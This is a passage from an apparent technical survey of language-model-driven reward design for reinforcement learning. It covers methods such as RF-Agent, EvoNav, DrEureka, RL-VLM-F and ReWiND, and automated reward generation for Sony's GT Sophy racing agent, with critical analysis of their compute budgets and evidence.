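GPT-4 Turbo gets the list of variables, a one-sentence task description and a small library of helper functions that a person wrote for the whole benchmark. For the two-handed tasks, three functions compute the distance between two objects, the distance from an object to its goal and the difference between two orientations. Sarukkai and colleagues say such a library takes minutes to write.

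Sarukkai and colleagues removed the library of helper functions on three tasks. Success fell slightly on two of them, but on CatchUnderarm, a throwing task, it fell from 0.76 to zero. Without the library, GPT-4 Turbo measured the distance to the goal correctly but added the object's speed as a second stage. They attribute the failure to this irrelevant variable, which led the agent to explore the wrong things. The rule for bins probably made this worse because it gives the last stage the finest bins, so the agent had 1,000 bins of speed to explore and only 20 bins of distance. The helper functions are trivial to write, so their main value may be as a hint about which quantities matter.

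The fixed procedure for making bins was just as important. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the bins itself, success on SwingCup fell from 0.97 to zero. Its code multiplied the results of three yes-or-no tests, one for each hand and one for the cup's orientation. This made the reward sparse again, because progress stayed at zero until the agent passed all three tests.

Two further tests examined parts of the method separately. Using the progress numbers directly as a dense reward gave an average success rate of 0.45. Keeping the novelty bonus but assigning states to bins with a general-purpose formula that used no knowledge of the task gave 0.34. Both are well below 0.59, although each result comes from one training run per task.

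For the two-handed tasks, the paper reports final success rates but not how quickly agents reached them. It measures sample efficiency on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and a sparse reward. In those experiments, the progress function replaced random network distillation (RND), a standard way of measuring novelty with a neural network, inside a more elaborate exploration method.

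| Maze | Interactions with progress function | Interactions with RND |
|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor, smallest | 2 million | 5 million |
| KeyCorridor, largest | 12 million | 17 million |
| ObstructedMaze, full | 29 million | 72 million |

The figures give the interactions needed to reach a fixed task reward, so they can be used to calculate when a search has saved more training than it used. In the full ObstructedMaze, each run saves 43 million interactions. If someone has to train agents on four progress functions to find a good one, the search uses 4 × 29 million, or 116 million, interactions. That is more than a single run with RND uses, but the total savings exceed it by the third later run.

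The helper library contributes far more here than on the two-handed tasks. It includes a search algorithm that finds the shortest path around walls between two squares, and a function that finds objects along that path. Having the shortest path makes progress through the maze easy to measure. The comparison also has no hand-designed dense reward, and one built from the same shortest path would have been a strong baseline.

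### RF-Agent: a better search at the same cost

In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the training that a large search requires and try to get a better reward from it. They criticize Eureka for building only on its latest winning reward and discarding the others. RF-Agent keeps every reward it has tried in a tree that links each one to the reward it came from.

RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to choose which reward to develop next. It follows the branches with the highest value, which combines the scores found there, a bonus for rarely tried branches, and the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. This estimate helps early on, when most candidates score near zero on a hard task, and it loses weight as the search goes on.

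The language model then writes eight new rewards from the chosen one. Some change its terms or weights, some borrow from the best rewards elsewhere in the tree, one draws on the whole series of revisions that led to it, and one has to be as different as possible.

The tests compared RF-Agent with Eureka and Revolve. Revolve evolves a population of rewards and normally uses human feedback, but in these tests it received automatic feedback. All three methods got the same number of candidate rewards, 80 for each of seven Isaac Gym tasks and 512 for each of ten two-handed tasks, which makes the comparison between them much fairer than most. The baselines also included the benchmark's hand-designed reward, but with no count of the trials used to design it, so the tests provide little evidence about how automated design compares with design by hand.

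For Isaac Gym, Gao and colleagues average the normalized score from Eureka's tests, but without the limit of 3 per task. A score of 1 matches the hand-designed reward. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent scored 2.68, Revolve 2.03 and Eureka 2.00. More than half of RF-Agent's score comes from a single task, opening a cabinet. Because the hand-designed reward succeeded only 11% of the time on this task and the sparse reward 4%, RF-Agent's 79% gives a score of almost 11. The table gives the averages for the other six tasks, recalculated from the published results.

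| Method | With GPT-4o mini | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Revolve | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.25 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent still comes first, but its lead is moderate with GPT-4o and clear only with the smaller model. A good search procedure seems to matter most when the model's individual proposals are weak. On the two-handed tasks, which used only the smaller model, agents also learned faster from RF-Agent's final rewards than from those of the other two methods.

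Gao and colleagues state that RF-Agent does not reduce the number of training runs. A search on one two-handed task, with 512 candidates each trained for the benchmark's standard 100 million interactions, would use about 51 billion. If the resulting reward halved the interactions needed for each later run, the search would break even after 1,024 of those runs. A search took 40 hours on four graphics processors, and 9 hours for an Isaac Gym task. The language model cost 32 cents for all 80 candidates on the Ant task. The number of tokens, on which CARD compared favourably with Eureka, is therefore a poor measure of the resources a search uses.

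### EvoNav: cheap tests before full training

Crowd navigation is a harder case for a large search because the simulation is slow. In *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to cross a 12-metre square among up to 20 moving people. EvoNav works on eight candidate rewards at a time and tests them in stages, starting with the one that needs the least computation.

- **Recorded trajectories:** a program ranks ten recorded trajectories in each of 100 scenes by simple rules about success, progress and collisions. It then ranks them by the candidate reward and measures how well the two rankings agree. After each of ten rounds, the language model revises the candidates. No agent trains at all.
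- **Short training:** a small policy trains on each candidate for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward after seeing the results. This happens 16 times.
- **Full training:** a normal policy trains on each candidate for 10 million interactions, in three rounds.

The test on recordings resembles CARD's check, but it doesn't need an initial training run to produce the recordings, and it compares the whole ranking instead of only comparing successes with failures.

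The rewards in the next table were all used to train the same network in the same way. The hand-designed reward comes from CrowdNav++, an established navigation method. The last column shows the share of time the robot intrudes on positions people are about to occupy.

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Intrusion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 89.35% | 7.88% | 4.18 |
| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 7.26 |
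| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 7.71 |

EvoNav's robot reaches its goal more often and hits fewer people than the robot with the hand-designed reward, but it gets in people's way nearly twice as much. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much someone values pedestrians' comfort, and CrowdNav++'s designers may have valued it more.

The differences in success rate are also less certain than the decimals suggest. In a separate comparison of language models, Zhao and colleagues report 84.3% for the hand-designed reward and 91.2% for EvoNav with the same model as before. EvoNav beats the hand-designed reward in both comparisons, but its success rate differs by 2 percentage points between them, slightly more than its lead over CARD.

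The EvoNav paper compares methods without matching their search budgets. EvoNav took 9.2 hours on a GPU and CARD took 36, and the paper gives no search budget for Eureka. According to its published procedure, EvoNav trains eight candidates in each of three full rounds, for a total of 24 full runs. At that rate, 36 hours would be enough for about 94 runs, but CARD normally needs two or three. Either CARD ran with a much larger search than its designers intended, or the times include something other than training. The claimed saving of 74% is therefore hard to interpret.

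EvoNav's stages provide better evidence that tests can work with little computation. The reward produced using only the recorded trajectories led to a success rate of 90.11%, slightly above that of the hand-designed reward. Adding the short training runs raised it to 92.93%. The 24 full runs, which must account for most of the computing time, added only 0.29 points, less than the margin of error. They lowered collisions from 5.85% to 4.47%, but timeouts rose from 1.35% to 2.31%. A team with limited computing time could stop after the short runs with little loss in performance.

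This would be risky on a task where short training is misleading. Zhao and colleagues argue that it isn't misleading here, because the candidates' results have a similar distribution in all three stages. But two stages can have the same distribution of results even if the best candidates in one are the worst in the other. A rank correlation between the stages would settle the question, but the paper describes this test without reporting any values.

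## Rewards for real robots and from camera images

The searches described so far all ran in simulators, where a reward function can read every object's exact position and a failed run wastes only computing time. A real robot has cameras and joint sensors, but usually no sensor that measures an object's exact position. It also gathers experience slowly. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) trained a pair of real robot arms at about 50,000 steps an hour. At that pace, one training run of 100 million steps, the standard length on the two-handed benchmark, would take 83 days nonstop, and a Eureka search with 80 candidates would take about 18 years. A badly designed reward can also teach a real robot movements that overload its motors or make it fall.

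Researchers can avoid much of this by finding the reward in simulation and moving only the finished policy to the robot. They can instead compute the reward from camera images, which are also available in the real world.

### DrEureka: from simulation to a real robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) added two steps to Eureka's search loop so that the resulting policies would work on real robots. In the main test, the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to run forward at 2 m/s.

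The reward search works as before, except that the task description now includes safety instructions. It tells GPT-4 that the policy will run on a real robot, that the torso should stay level and about 0.34 m above the ground, and that the legs should move smoothly and stay within their joint limits. The search produced this reward:

R = e^(−|v − 2|) · e^(−5|h − 0.34|) · e^(−5g) · J · e^(−0.1c)

Here v is the forward speed, h the height of the torso, g the error in its orientation and c the change in the action since the last step. J is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, a robot can't make up for a dangerous posture by running at the right speed. A robot whose torso is 0.2 m too low loses 63% of the reward, and one with a joint beyond its limit gets no reward.

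Without the safety instructions, GPT-4 wrote a reward for speed with mild penalties for jerky actions and rotation. The resulting policy ran at 1.83 m/s in simulation, compared with 1.70 m/s for the safer reward, but it dragged its hip and three of its feet along the ground. On the real track, the robot fell on its face at the starting line. With the safer reward and no other changes, it ran at 1.21 m/s.

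The remaining steps deal with differences between the simulator and the real world. Engineers often vary the simulated physics during training, for example by making the floor more or less slippery, so that the policy learns to cope with conditions it hasn't met. This is called domain randomization. If the range is too narrow, the policy may fail on the real robot, and if it is too wide, the task may become impossible to learn. DrEureka chooses the range as follows:

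1. A program takes the policy from the reward search and tests it in simulation with one physical property changed at a time. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. For gravity, it tried changes of up to 10 m/s² in either direction and kept a range of ±1.
2. GPT-4 receives these ranges and picks narrower ones, with reasons. In one example it chose ±0.2 for gravity, to represent slight slopes. It does this 16 times independently.
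3. PPO trains new policies with the same reward under each of the 16 settings, and the finished policies go onto the robot without further training.

Policies trained under different physics can't easily be compared in simulation, so Ma and colleagues tested the policies from all 16 settings on a real five-metre track. They compared them with a policy trained using a reward and randomization settings that robotics researchers had designed for the same robot.

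| Reward | Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Hand-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| DrEureka | Hand-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |

The average speed across the 16 settings is the fairer figure, because finding the best setting requires trying them all on the robot. This average is 26% higher than the speed of the hand-designed configuration. But the generated reward contributes little of this gain by itself. With the hand-designed physics randomization, it gave 1.35 m/s, compared with 1.32 m/s for the hand-designed reward. Most of the improvement came when GPT-4 also chose the randomization. No run combined the hand-designed reward with GPT-4's randomization,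 so we can't tell whether that combination would have improved speed as much.

The number of trials was small. Ma and colleagues trained three seeds per setting but don't state how often each policy ran on the track. Some of the published figures suggest very few runs. For example, three runs of 5, 5 and 4.5 m would give the reported mean of 4.83 m and standard deviation of 0.29. The hand-designed policy also had a harder task, since it had learned to run at many speeds, while DrEureka's policies only had to learn one.

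The second test used a robot hand that had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. The policy received only the hand's joint angles, but the reward could use the cube's exact speed and height because training took place in simulation. The best DrEureka policy turned the cube by 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, and the hand-designed policy turned it by 3.24. The average over DrEureka's settings was 4.67 radians, with a standard deviation of 3.55. Those policies held the cube for 16 seconds on average, while the hand-designed policy never dropped it.

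Ma and colleagues also used DrEureka for a task with no existing reward, balancing the four-legged robot on a yoga ball. The simulator could only model a rigid ball. On a real yoga ball, the robot stayed up for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where a person held it on a horizontal leash, and for over four minutes in an outdoor demonstration. These results are impressive evidence of transfer, but there was no baseline to compare them with.

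All the learning took place in simulation, so the hardware results can't show that a robot needs fewer samples. Ma and colleagues compare learning speed in simulation, using the hand-designed randomization for both rewards. Agents learned faster and reached a higher final speed with DrEureka's reward. With the hand-designed reward, they made little progress unless the target speed started low and rose gradually during training, as its designers had intended. The formulas suggest why, and the next table gives each reward's speed term as a share of its maximum when the target is fixed at 2 m/s.

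| Speed | Hand-designed | DrEureka |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | less than 0.001% | 14% |
| 1 m/s | 2% | 37% |
| 1.5 m/s | 37% | 61% |
| 2 m/s | 100% | 100% |

The hand-designed term gives a robot that is standing still almost no reward for starting to walk, so the term is nearly sparse at first. Gradually raising the target is a hand-designed solution to this problem, and DrEureka's wider reward curve makes that solution unnecessary. As with Eureka, the learning curves do not include the search for the reward function.

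### RL-VLM-F: comparing pairs of images

DrEureka's reward needs exact measurements, so it only works in the simulator. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, could judge progress from a picture instead. The simplest method measures how well a camera image matches a description such as "the drawer is open". *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes these similarity scores as often noisy, inconsistent and heavily dependent on the task's wording.

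Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, ask the model for comparisons instead of scores. A person describes the goal in a sentence, and the program repeats this loop:

1. The agent acts, and the program saves camera images. SAC trains the policy on the current reward model, a neural network that turns an image into a number. At the start, the reward model is random.
2. After every 4,000 steps, in the MetaWorld tasks, the program draws 40 random pairs of saved images. The vision-language model describes the two images in each pair and how they differ with respect to the goal. A second request turns this answer into a choice of the better image, or into "no difference", in which case the program discards the pair.
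3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.
4. The program recalculates the reward for all stored experience, and the agent carries on learning.

The third step uses a standard formula for turning choices into scores. If the reward model gives images A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), it predicts that B is better with probability

P(B better than A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

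With rewards of 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B, the predicted probability that B is preferred is 62%. If the vision-language model chose B, training widens the gap between the two rewards, and if it chose A, training narrows or reverses the gap. After thousands of comparisons, images closer to the goal tend to have higher rewards, even though nobody scored the images individually.

Wang and colleagues tested this on seven simulated tasks with five seeds each: balancing a pole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, moving a glass of water, and three MetaWorld tasks. They used Google's Gemini Pro to make the choices, except on the cloth task, where it did poorly and they used OpenAI's GPT-4V instead. The agents did better on every task than agents trained on similarity scores. They also did better than agents whose reward model learned from scores between 0 and 1 that the same vision-language model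 gave single images. On the MetaWorld drawer task, the reward learned from those scores stayed at zero throughout, probably because most of the scores were 0.

The main comparison with ground truth used the benchmark's hand-written reward to choose the better image in each pair. RL-VLM-F matched or beat this baseline on six of the seven tasks, all except folding cloth. This shows that the vision-language model's choices were good enough, but it doesn't compare RL-VLM-F with ordinary training on a hand-designed dense reward, because both versions learned a reward model from choices. An appendix adds learning curves for agents trained directly on the hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that RL-VLM-F matches these agents' final performance on most tasks, but they don't claim that it learns faster.

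On Sweep Into, where the robot sweeps a cube into a hole, RL-VLM-F outperformed learning from choices based on the hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the hand-written reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. The goal sentence, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", doesn't mention grasping and is already close to a reward function.

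The vision-language model chose correctly more often than incorrectly on every task, and it was more reliable when the two images showed clearly different amounts of progress. The learned rewards were still bumpy, and during an expert's successful attempt at Sweep Into, the reward didn't peak when the task was closest to completion.

RL-VLM-F's reward doesn't require exact measurements, but its policy still received the objects' positions from the simulator. For the MetaWorld tasks, the researchers moved the camera, started the gripper close to the object and made the robot transparent in the images so that it wouldn't distract from the object. They suggest that image-editing software could remove a real robot from the images, but they did not test the method on one.

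### Progress rewards from robot video

Video shows whether a gripper is about to pick up a cup or has just dropped it, while a single image does not. Robot recordings also show what normal progress on a task looks like.

*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that generates video from text. The model takes an instruction and a camera image of the starting position, and produces a sequence of eight images of the task being completed. The reward depends on how closely the robot's current view matches this sequence and how far through the sequence the robot has got. After matching the fourth image, the robot has to match the fifth before the sixth counts, so it can't skip a step such as grasping a door handle.

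On 11 MetaWorld tasks and two real ones, Chen and colleagues report that average success rates rose by 49.1% and 29.0% within the same number of training steps. They present this as an improvement over sparse rewards and earlier automated methods, which are easier to beat than a good hand-written dense reward.

ReWiND trains a reward model to estimate progress directly. The model takes the video so far and an instruction, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The training videos show successful demonstrations, and the target for each frame is its position in the video, so frame 3 of 10 has a target of 0.3. If the instruction belongs to a different video, the target is 0 for every frame.

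A reward model trained only on successes might learn that progress always goes up. ReWiND therefore plays some of the videos partly backwards. For example, it might show frames 1 to 6 of a 10-frame video and then frames 5, 4 and 3, with target progress values that rise to 0.6 and fall back to 0.3. If the robot had just grasped a cup in frame 6, the rewound video looks as if the robot then dropped it. This gives the reward model examples of failure that nobody had to record.

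For the MetaWorld tests, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open-X, a public collection of robot data. The 100 demonstrations mattered most for judging an agent's attempts. They had the model rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at unseen tasks, and measured the rank correlation with the true order.

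| Training data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.82 |
| Without Open-X | 0.76 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.56 |
| Without the 100 demonstrations | 0.18 |

The policy also starts with an advantage over the agents in earlier sections, because it first trains on the demonstrations, with rewards from the reward model. It then practises a new task that has no demonstrations. On eight such MetaWorld tasks, with three seeds each, the success rate after 100,000 steps, averaged over the middle half of the results, was 79% with ReWiND, about 40% with the Video-Language Critic (VLC), an earlier learned reward, and close to zero with a sparse reward. Zhang and colleagues report that ReWiND also did better earlier in training. But they chose the eight tasks because the initial policy already behaved reasonably on them, and they did not compare ReWiND with MetaWorld's hand-written dense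 rewards, which would have been easy in the simulator.

The real robot arms practised five tasks, such as folding a towel and opening a bin, for an hour each.

| Reward | Success before practice | Success after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 12% | 68% |
| VLC | 8% | 10% |

This is much better evidence about sample efficiency on hardware than DrEureka's, because the robot learned during those 50,000 steps instead of running a finished policy. It shows that a real robot can learn much more from the same amount of practice with one learned reward than with another, but not that either beats a hand-designed dense reward. A hand-designed dense reward would have needed a way to measure where the towel and the bin lid were.

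The practice also required a person to watch every attempt, signal success so that the robot received a bonus, and put the objects back afterwards. The result depended on the starting policy too. When that policy confidently performed the wrong task, ReWiND's reward did not correct it.

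## Gran Turismo: replacing the reward of a superhuman racing agent

Most of the hand-designed rewards that automated pipelines have beaten came with a benchmark, and some, such as the one for Kettle, were weak. It should be harder to replace a reward that specialists revised for years so that an agent could beat champions in public. Sony AI designed such a reward for its racing agent, GT Sophy.

GT Sophy drives in Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game for PlayStation consoles. It learned from its own driving, without human demonstrations, using a variant of SAC. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, report that within a day or two GT Sophy was faster than 95% of the human players in their data. It then trained for at least nine more days to gain a few tenths of a second per lap. In July 2021, four copies of GT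 Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best players, 86 points to 70. The researchers then improved the training, the network and parts of the reward, and GT Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52.

### GT Sophy's reward

The 2022 reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. The designers tuned the weights by hand, separately for each of three tracks.

| Term | What it measures | Why the designers included it |
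|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the track, counted only while the car is on course | To give early feedback for driving fast |
| Off-course penalty | Time off course, multiplied by speed squared | To stop the car from cutting corners |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by speed squared | To teach the car to avoid walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty | How far the tyres slide away from their direction | To keep the car controllable |
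| Passing bonus | Metres gained or lost on nearby opponents | With progress alone, the agent followed fast opponents instead of overtaking |
| Any-collision penalty | Any contact with another car, regardless of fault | To close loopholes in rules about fault |
| Rear-end penalty | Squared difference in velocity on hitting a car in front | Bumps from behind often make opponents lose control |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Contact that the agent probably caused, on one track only | Raising the any-collision penalty there made the agent timid |

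The passing bonus takes away as much for losing ground as it gives for gaining it, so the agent can't earn more by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking. Potential-based shaping prevents such loops in the same way. The off-course penalty also made the agent faster. Without it, the average best lap on one track rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the course limits fell from 98% to 90%.

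The designers had the most trouble with collisions. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), early agents received a penalty for every collision and sometimes became too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way. With very large penalties, an agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and drove on alone. The team next tried to penalize only collisions the agent had caused, but the agent found loopholes in every rule they wrote. Just over a week before the July event, test drivers warned that the agents would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship.

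The team then combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for flagrant cases. Sony AI says the agents were by then better drivers and trained against a better mix of opponents, so this no longer made them timid. A penalty that had failed early in the project worked later, much as the rankings of rewards in Booth and colleagues' grid changed with the training settings.

The designers have since revised the reward, which still has eight terms. Two penalties for abrupt or frequent steering changes have replaced the tyre-slip penalty, and one collision penalty now depends on an estimate of who was at fault. Sony AI says in *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that the reward took years of repeated design and extensive experiments.

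### From an instruction to a racing reward

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to replace the current version with a generated reward. Michel Ma, the first author, is not the Ma who led Eureka, and the other five authors had all worked on GT Sophy. Eureka needs a success metric to choose between candidates, but good sportsmanship is hard to express as a formula. The new pipeline instead compares how the trained agents drive:

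1. A person writes the goal in a sentence, here to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the goal and a commented list of the game's variables, but not the code that runs the game. It describes the terms of a reward in words, then writes code for each term and chooses the weights. It does this ten times, and a program sends back any code that fails to run.
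3. A filter selects five of the ten rewards.
4. An agent trains on each of the five for a fifth of a normal training run.
5. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in pairs, and a program picks the best one from the results.
6. A person watches the best agent and comments on its driving. GPT-4o receives these comments, the agent's reward and a record of each term's value during training, and then writes ten new rewards.

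The pipeline goes through four rounds and returns the best reward from the last round. A new agent then trains on this reward for a full run.

The filter in step 3 works much like CARD's check, but it uses all the pairs of drives that the vision-language model has compared so far. If a new reward favours the same drive as the model in P out of n pairs, its score is

σ = (2P − n)/n

A reward that agrees on 8 of 10 pairs scores 0.6, and one that agrees on 5 scores 0. The first round has no stored pairs for the filter to check rewards against.

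To compare agents in step 5, the pipeline takes each agent's first lap, or the first three minutes if the lap takes longer, and cuts the video into 15-second clips. The vision-language model gets a clip from each agent side by side, together with the game's data for every frame, and describes the differences. A language model then reads all the descriptions and has to choose one of the two agents. Five agents make ten pairs, and the pipeline turns the ten choices into a score for each agent using the formula that RL-VLM-F uses for images.

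Training is the most resource-intensive step, and a second replay buffer makes the short runs more useful. GT Sophy's algorithm learns from a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience. From the second round on, each new agent also learns from a second buffer of 100,000 entries collected by the previous round's best agent, so it has examples of competent driving before it can drive well itself. In Ma and colleagues' tests with five finished rewards, the second buffer could help considerably early in training, but agents with and without it ended up driving similarly.

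### The training budget

Ma and colleagues measure training in epochs of 6,000 steps. They say a normal GT Sophy training run takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The times in the table assume that shorter runs take proportionally less time and that the candidates train one after another.

| Training | Epochs | Normal runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate reward | 300 | 0.2 | 2 days |
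| One search, 20 candidates | 6,000 | 4 | 40 days |
| Final agent | 1,500 | 1 | 10 days |

With five sets of equipment, the 20 candidates could train in about eight days. The experiments used ten searches and trained three final agents on each finished reward. A training step here is an update to the neural networks, so these figures don't give the number of interactions with the game.

The search is equivalent to four normal runs, compared with 80 for Eureka. Most of the reduction comes from generating fewer candidate rewards and stopping each training run early. As with ORSO, stopping early risks discarding a good reward that starts slowly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had probably not converged after 300 epochs, but consider them usually good enough to compare.

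The paper compares final performance after 1,500 epochs and doesn't test whether agents learn faster from the generated rewards than from GT Sophy's. We therefore can't calculate how many later training runs it would take for faster learning to make up for the compute used in the search. The search replaces a lot of design work, but nobody has published how many training runs GT Sophy's designers used.

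### Races against the built-in drivers

All the tests used one car on one track. The agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 cars driven by the game's built-in AI. Ma and colleagues ran 100 races per agent and kept the middle half of the results. They measured the time an agent spent touching other cars as a stand-in for sportsmanship, and the time it spent off the course as a stand-in for obeying the rules. They set limits on both at the highest values among five GT Sophy agents, and counted any agent that exceeded them as finishing last. This biased the test in GT Sophy's favour, because GT Sophy could not fail it.

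The experiment included ten searches with the full pipeline and ten with each of two simpler versions. One copied Text2Reward by writing a single reward per round and revising it after human comments. The other replaced the person's comments with a language model's description of the driving.

| Method | Searches within the limits | Searches with better average placing than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance to the first car |
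|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| Text2Reward version | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | | | 318 m |
| Human expert | | | 549 m |

The best generated reward performed strongly. Its agents were 75 metres closer to the leader than GT Sophy, with standard deviations of 9 and 17 metres, even though they trained with settings that Sony had chosen for GT Sophy. But this reward was the best of ten searches, and on these figures a single search would have about a 30% chance of beating GT Sophy.

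The human expert had over 25 years of experience with the game and regularly ranked in the top 5% of players, well below the champions that GT Sophy raced in 2021. The new agents were much closer to the leader than this expert was, but the evaluation included no races against people or GT Sophy, and the paper gives no lap times. Racing against people could expose other faults, as it did in 2021, when human test drivers discovered the aggressive driving that nearly disqualified GT Sophy. A committee used their reports to choose the final policies.

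The advantage over the Text2Reward version is less certain. If both methods were equally likely to beat GT Sophy, a split at least as uneven as three successes to one would occur about 58% of the time. The full pipeline also trained five times as many candidates. Five Text2Reward searches would use as much training, and if each had a one in ten chance of beating GT Sophy, at least one would succeed 41% of the time. But people would have to comment on five times as many agents and still identify the best one. The pipeline's clearer benefit is that it compares many agents without more human work.

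The evidence that human comments help is much firmer. If they made no difference, a split as uneven as ten against three in the first column would occur about 0.3% of the time. Without them, the searches diverged in performance from round to round, and most of the final agents touched other cars or left the course for too long. Sony AI suggests that the most demanding step in applying reinforcement learning to a new field can now be automated where people can state the goal in words. In these experiments, a sentence was enough to occasionally produce an excellent agent, but reliable results also required a person, in this case one of the authors, to watch the agents and correct the reward.

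Ma and colleagues list this dependence on a person as a limitation. They also say that the method needs a lot of compute, because each search trains many agents and writing working reward code requires a large language model. They expect the method to work in other environments because no part of it is specific to Gran Turismo, but they have not tested this.

### The automatic judge and the filter

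To check the vision-language model's choices, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare agents from ten randomly chosen rounds. At least two people judged each pair, without knowing which agent was which. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
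| Model with video only | 63.0% |

Given both game data and video, the model agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Adding video to the game data raised agreement by less than three percentage points, although the people had judged from video alone. The result supports automatic comparison in a simulator that reports positions and speeds exactly, but it is much weaker evidence for judging a real car from camera footage.

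The filter probably contributed little. Ma and colleagues tested how well its scores predicted which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent, and found that it needed about 100 stored comparisons to do clearly better than guessing. A search adds ten comparisons per round, so the filter has only 30 when it makes its last selection. It may well have picked five of the ten rewards more or less at random. A team could reuse comparisons from earlier searches so that the filter starts with more data.

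### Similar terms, different weights

GPT-4o mostly chose the same kinds of reward terms as GT Sophy's designers. All 200 generated rewards that Ma and colleagues examined contained terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track. Terms for smooth driving appeared in 91% and terms for clean overtaking in 59%. Wurman and colleagues had published GT Sophy's reward terms in 2022, so GPT-4o may have learned some of them from its training data.

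When Ma and colleagues computed the generated rewards and GT Sophy's reward on the same drives, the two differed noticeably, even after a program had adjusted the generated weights to match GT Sophy's reward as closely as possible. Resemblance to GT Sophy's reward was only weakly correlated with how well an agent placed (−0.18).

The generated rewards resembled each other much more closely. When the program adjusted their weights to match the best generated reward, the average correlation rose to nearly 1. Good and bad candidates therefore contained much the same information and differed mainly in their weights, which GPT-4o had chosen without special tuning.

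To test whether better weights alone would be enough, Ma and colleagues took the final rewards from two poor searches, adjusted their weights to match the best reward and trained new agents. Performance improved in one case. In the other, the agents finished higher but collided more, even though the adjusted reward was almost perfectly correlated with the best one. Small differences between rewards can apparently still matter. This adjustment also requires a good reward to match, so it can't be used to find one. As with Eureka, a useful baseline would have been an automated search over the weights of the existing hand-designed reward.

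### Reversing and drifting

The pipeline also produced two behaviours that nobody had tried to train in Gran Turismo 7 before. One instruction was for an agent that always races in reverse, as fast as possible, and the other was for one that races normally but drifts as much as it can. Both instructions included the usual racing rules.

One search was enough for each, judging by how the agents drove. Ma and colleagues say they can't tell how close either agent is to the best possible performance, and there was no hand-designed reward for comparison. Still, these tests show a practical use for the pipeline. Replacing GT Sophy's existing reward saves no design work, but generating a reward for a new driving style saves somebody from designing one or revising the old one.

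## A controlled comparison in grid worlds and locomotion

Ma and colleagues repeated their whole Gran Turismo search ten times, but only on one track. Many other experiments used one generated reward per task to train several agents, so they don't show how well another reward from the same pipeline would have done. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate reward for each seed on each of 13 tasks. They also trained agents on hand-designed rewards with the same learning algorithm. Youting Wang, the first author, is not the Wang who led RL-VLM-F.

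### The tasks and the five conditions

Nine of the tasks come from MiniGrid, which Sarukkai and colleagues also used. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of a grid world and can turn, move forward, pick up objects and open doors. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in an eight-by-eight grid. The other four tasks run in MuJoCo. In two of them a robot arm reaches for a target, and in the other two, HalfCheetah and Hopper, a simulated robot moves forward as fast as it can.

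Agents trained under five conditions:

- no shaping, which means the reward that comes with the environment
- a one-shot reward from a language model
- a generated reward after up to three revisions
- a hand-designed reward with tuned bonuses
- a curiosity bonus from RND, which pays the agent for reaching unfamiliar states

All agents learned with PPO, and most conditions had ten seeds. The language model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In MiniGrid, the final agents trained for 3,000 episodes, and their score was the success rate over the last 100 episodes.

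### The probe run and the revision

CARD and Eureka give the language model numbers from training and let it work out what went wrong. Wang and colleagues add a short list of rules that turn the numbers into a diagnosis:

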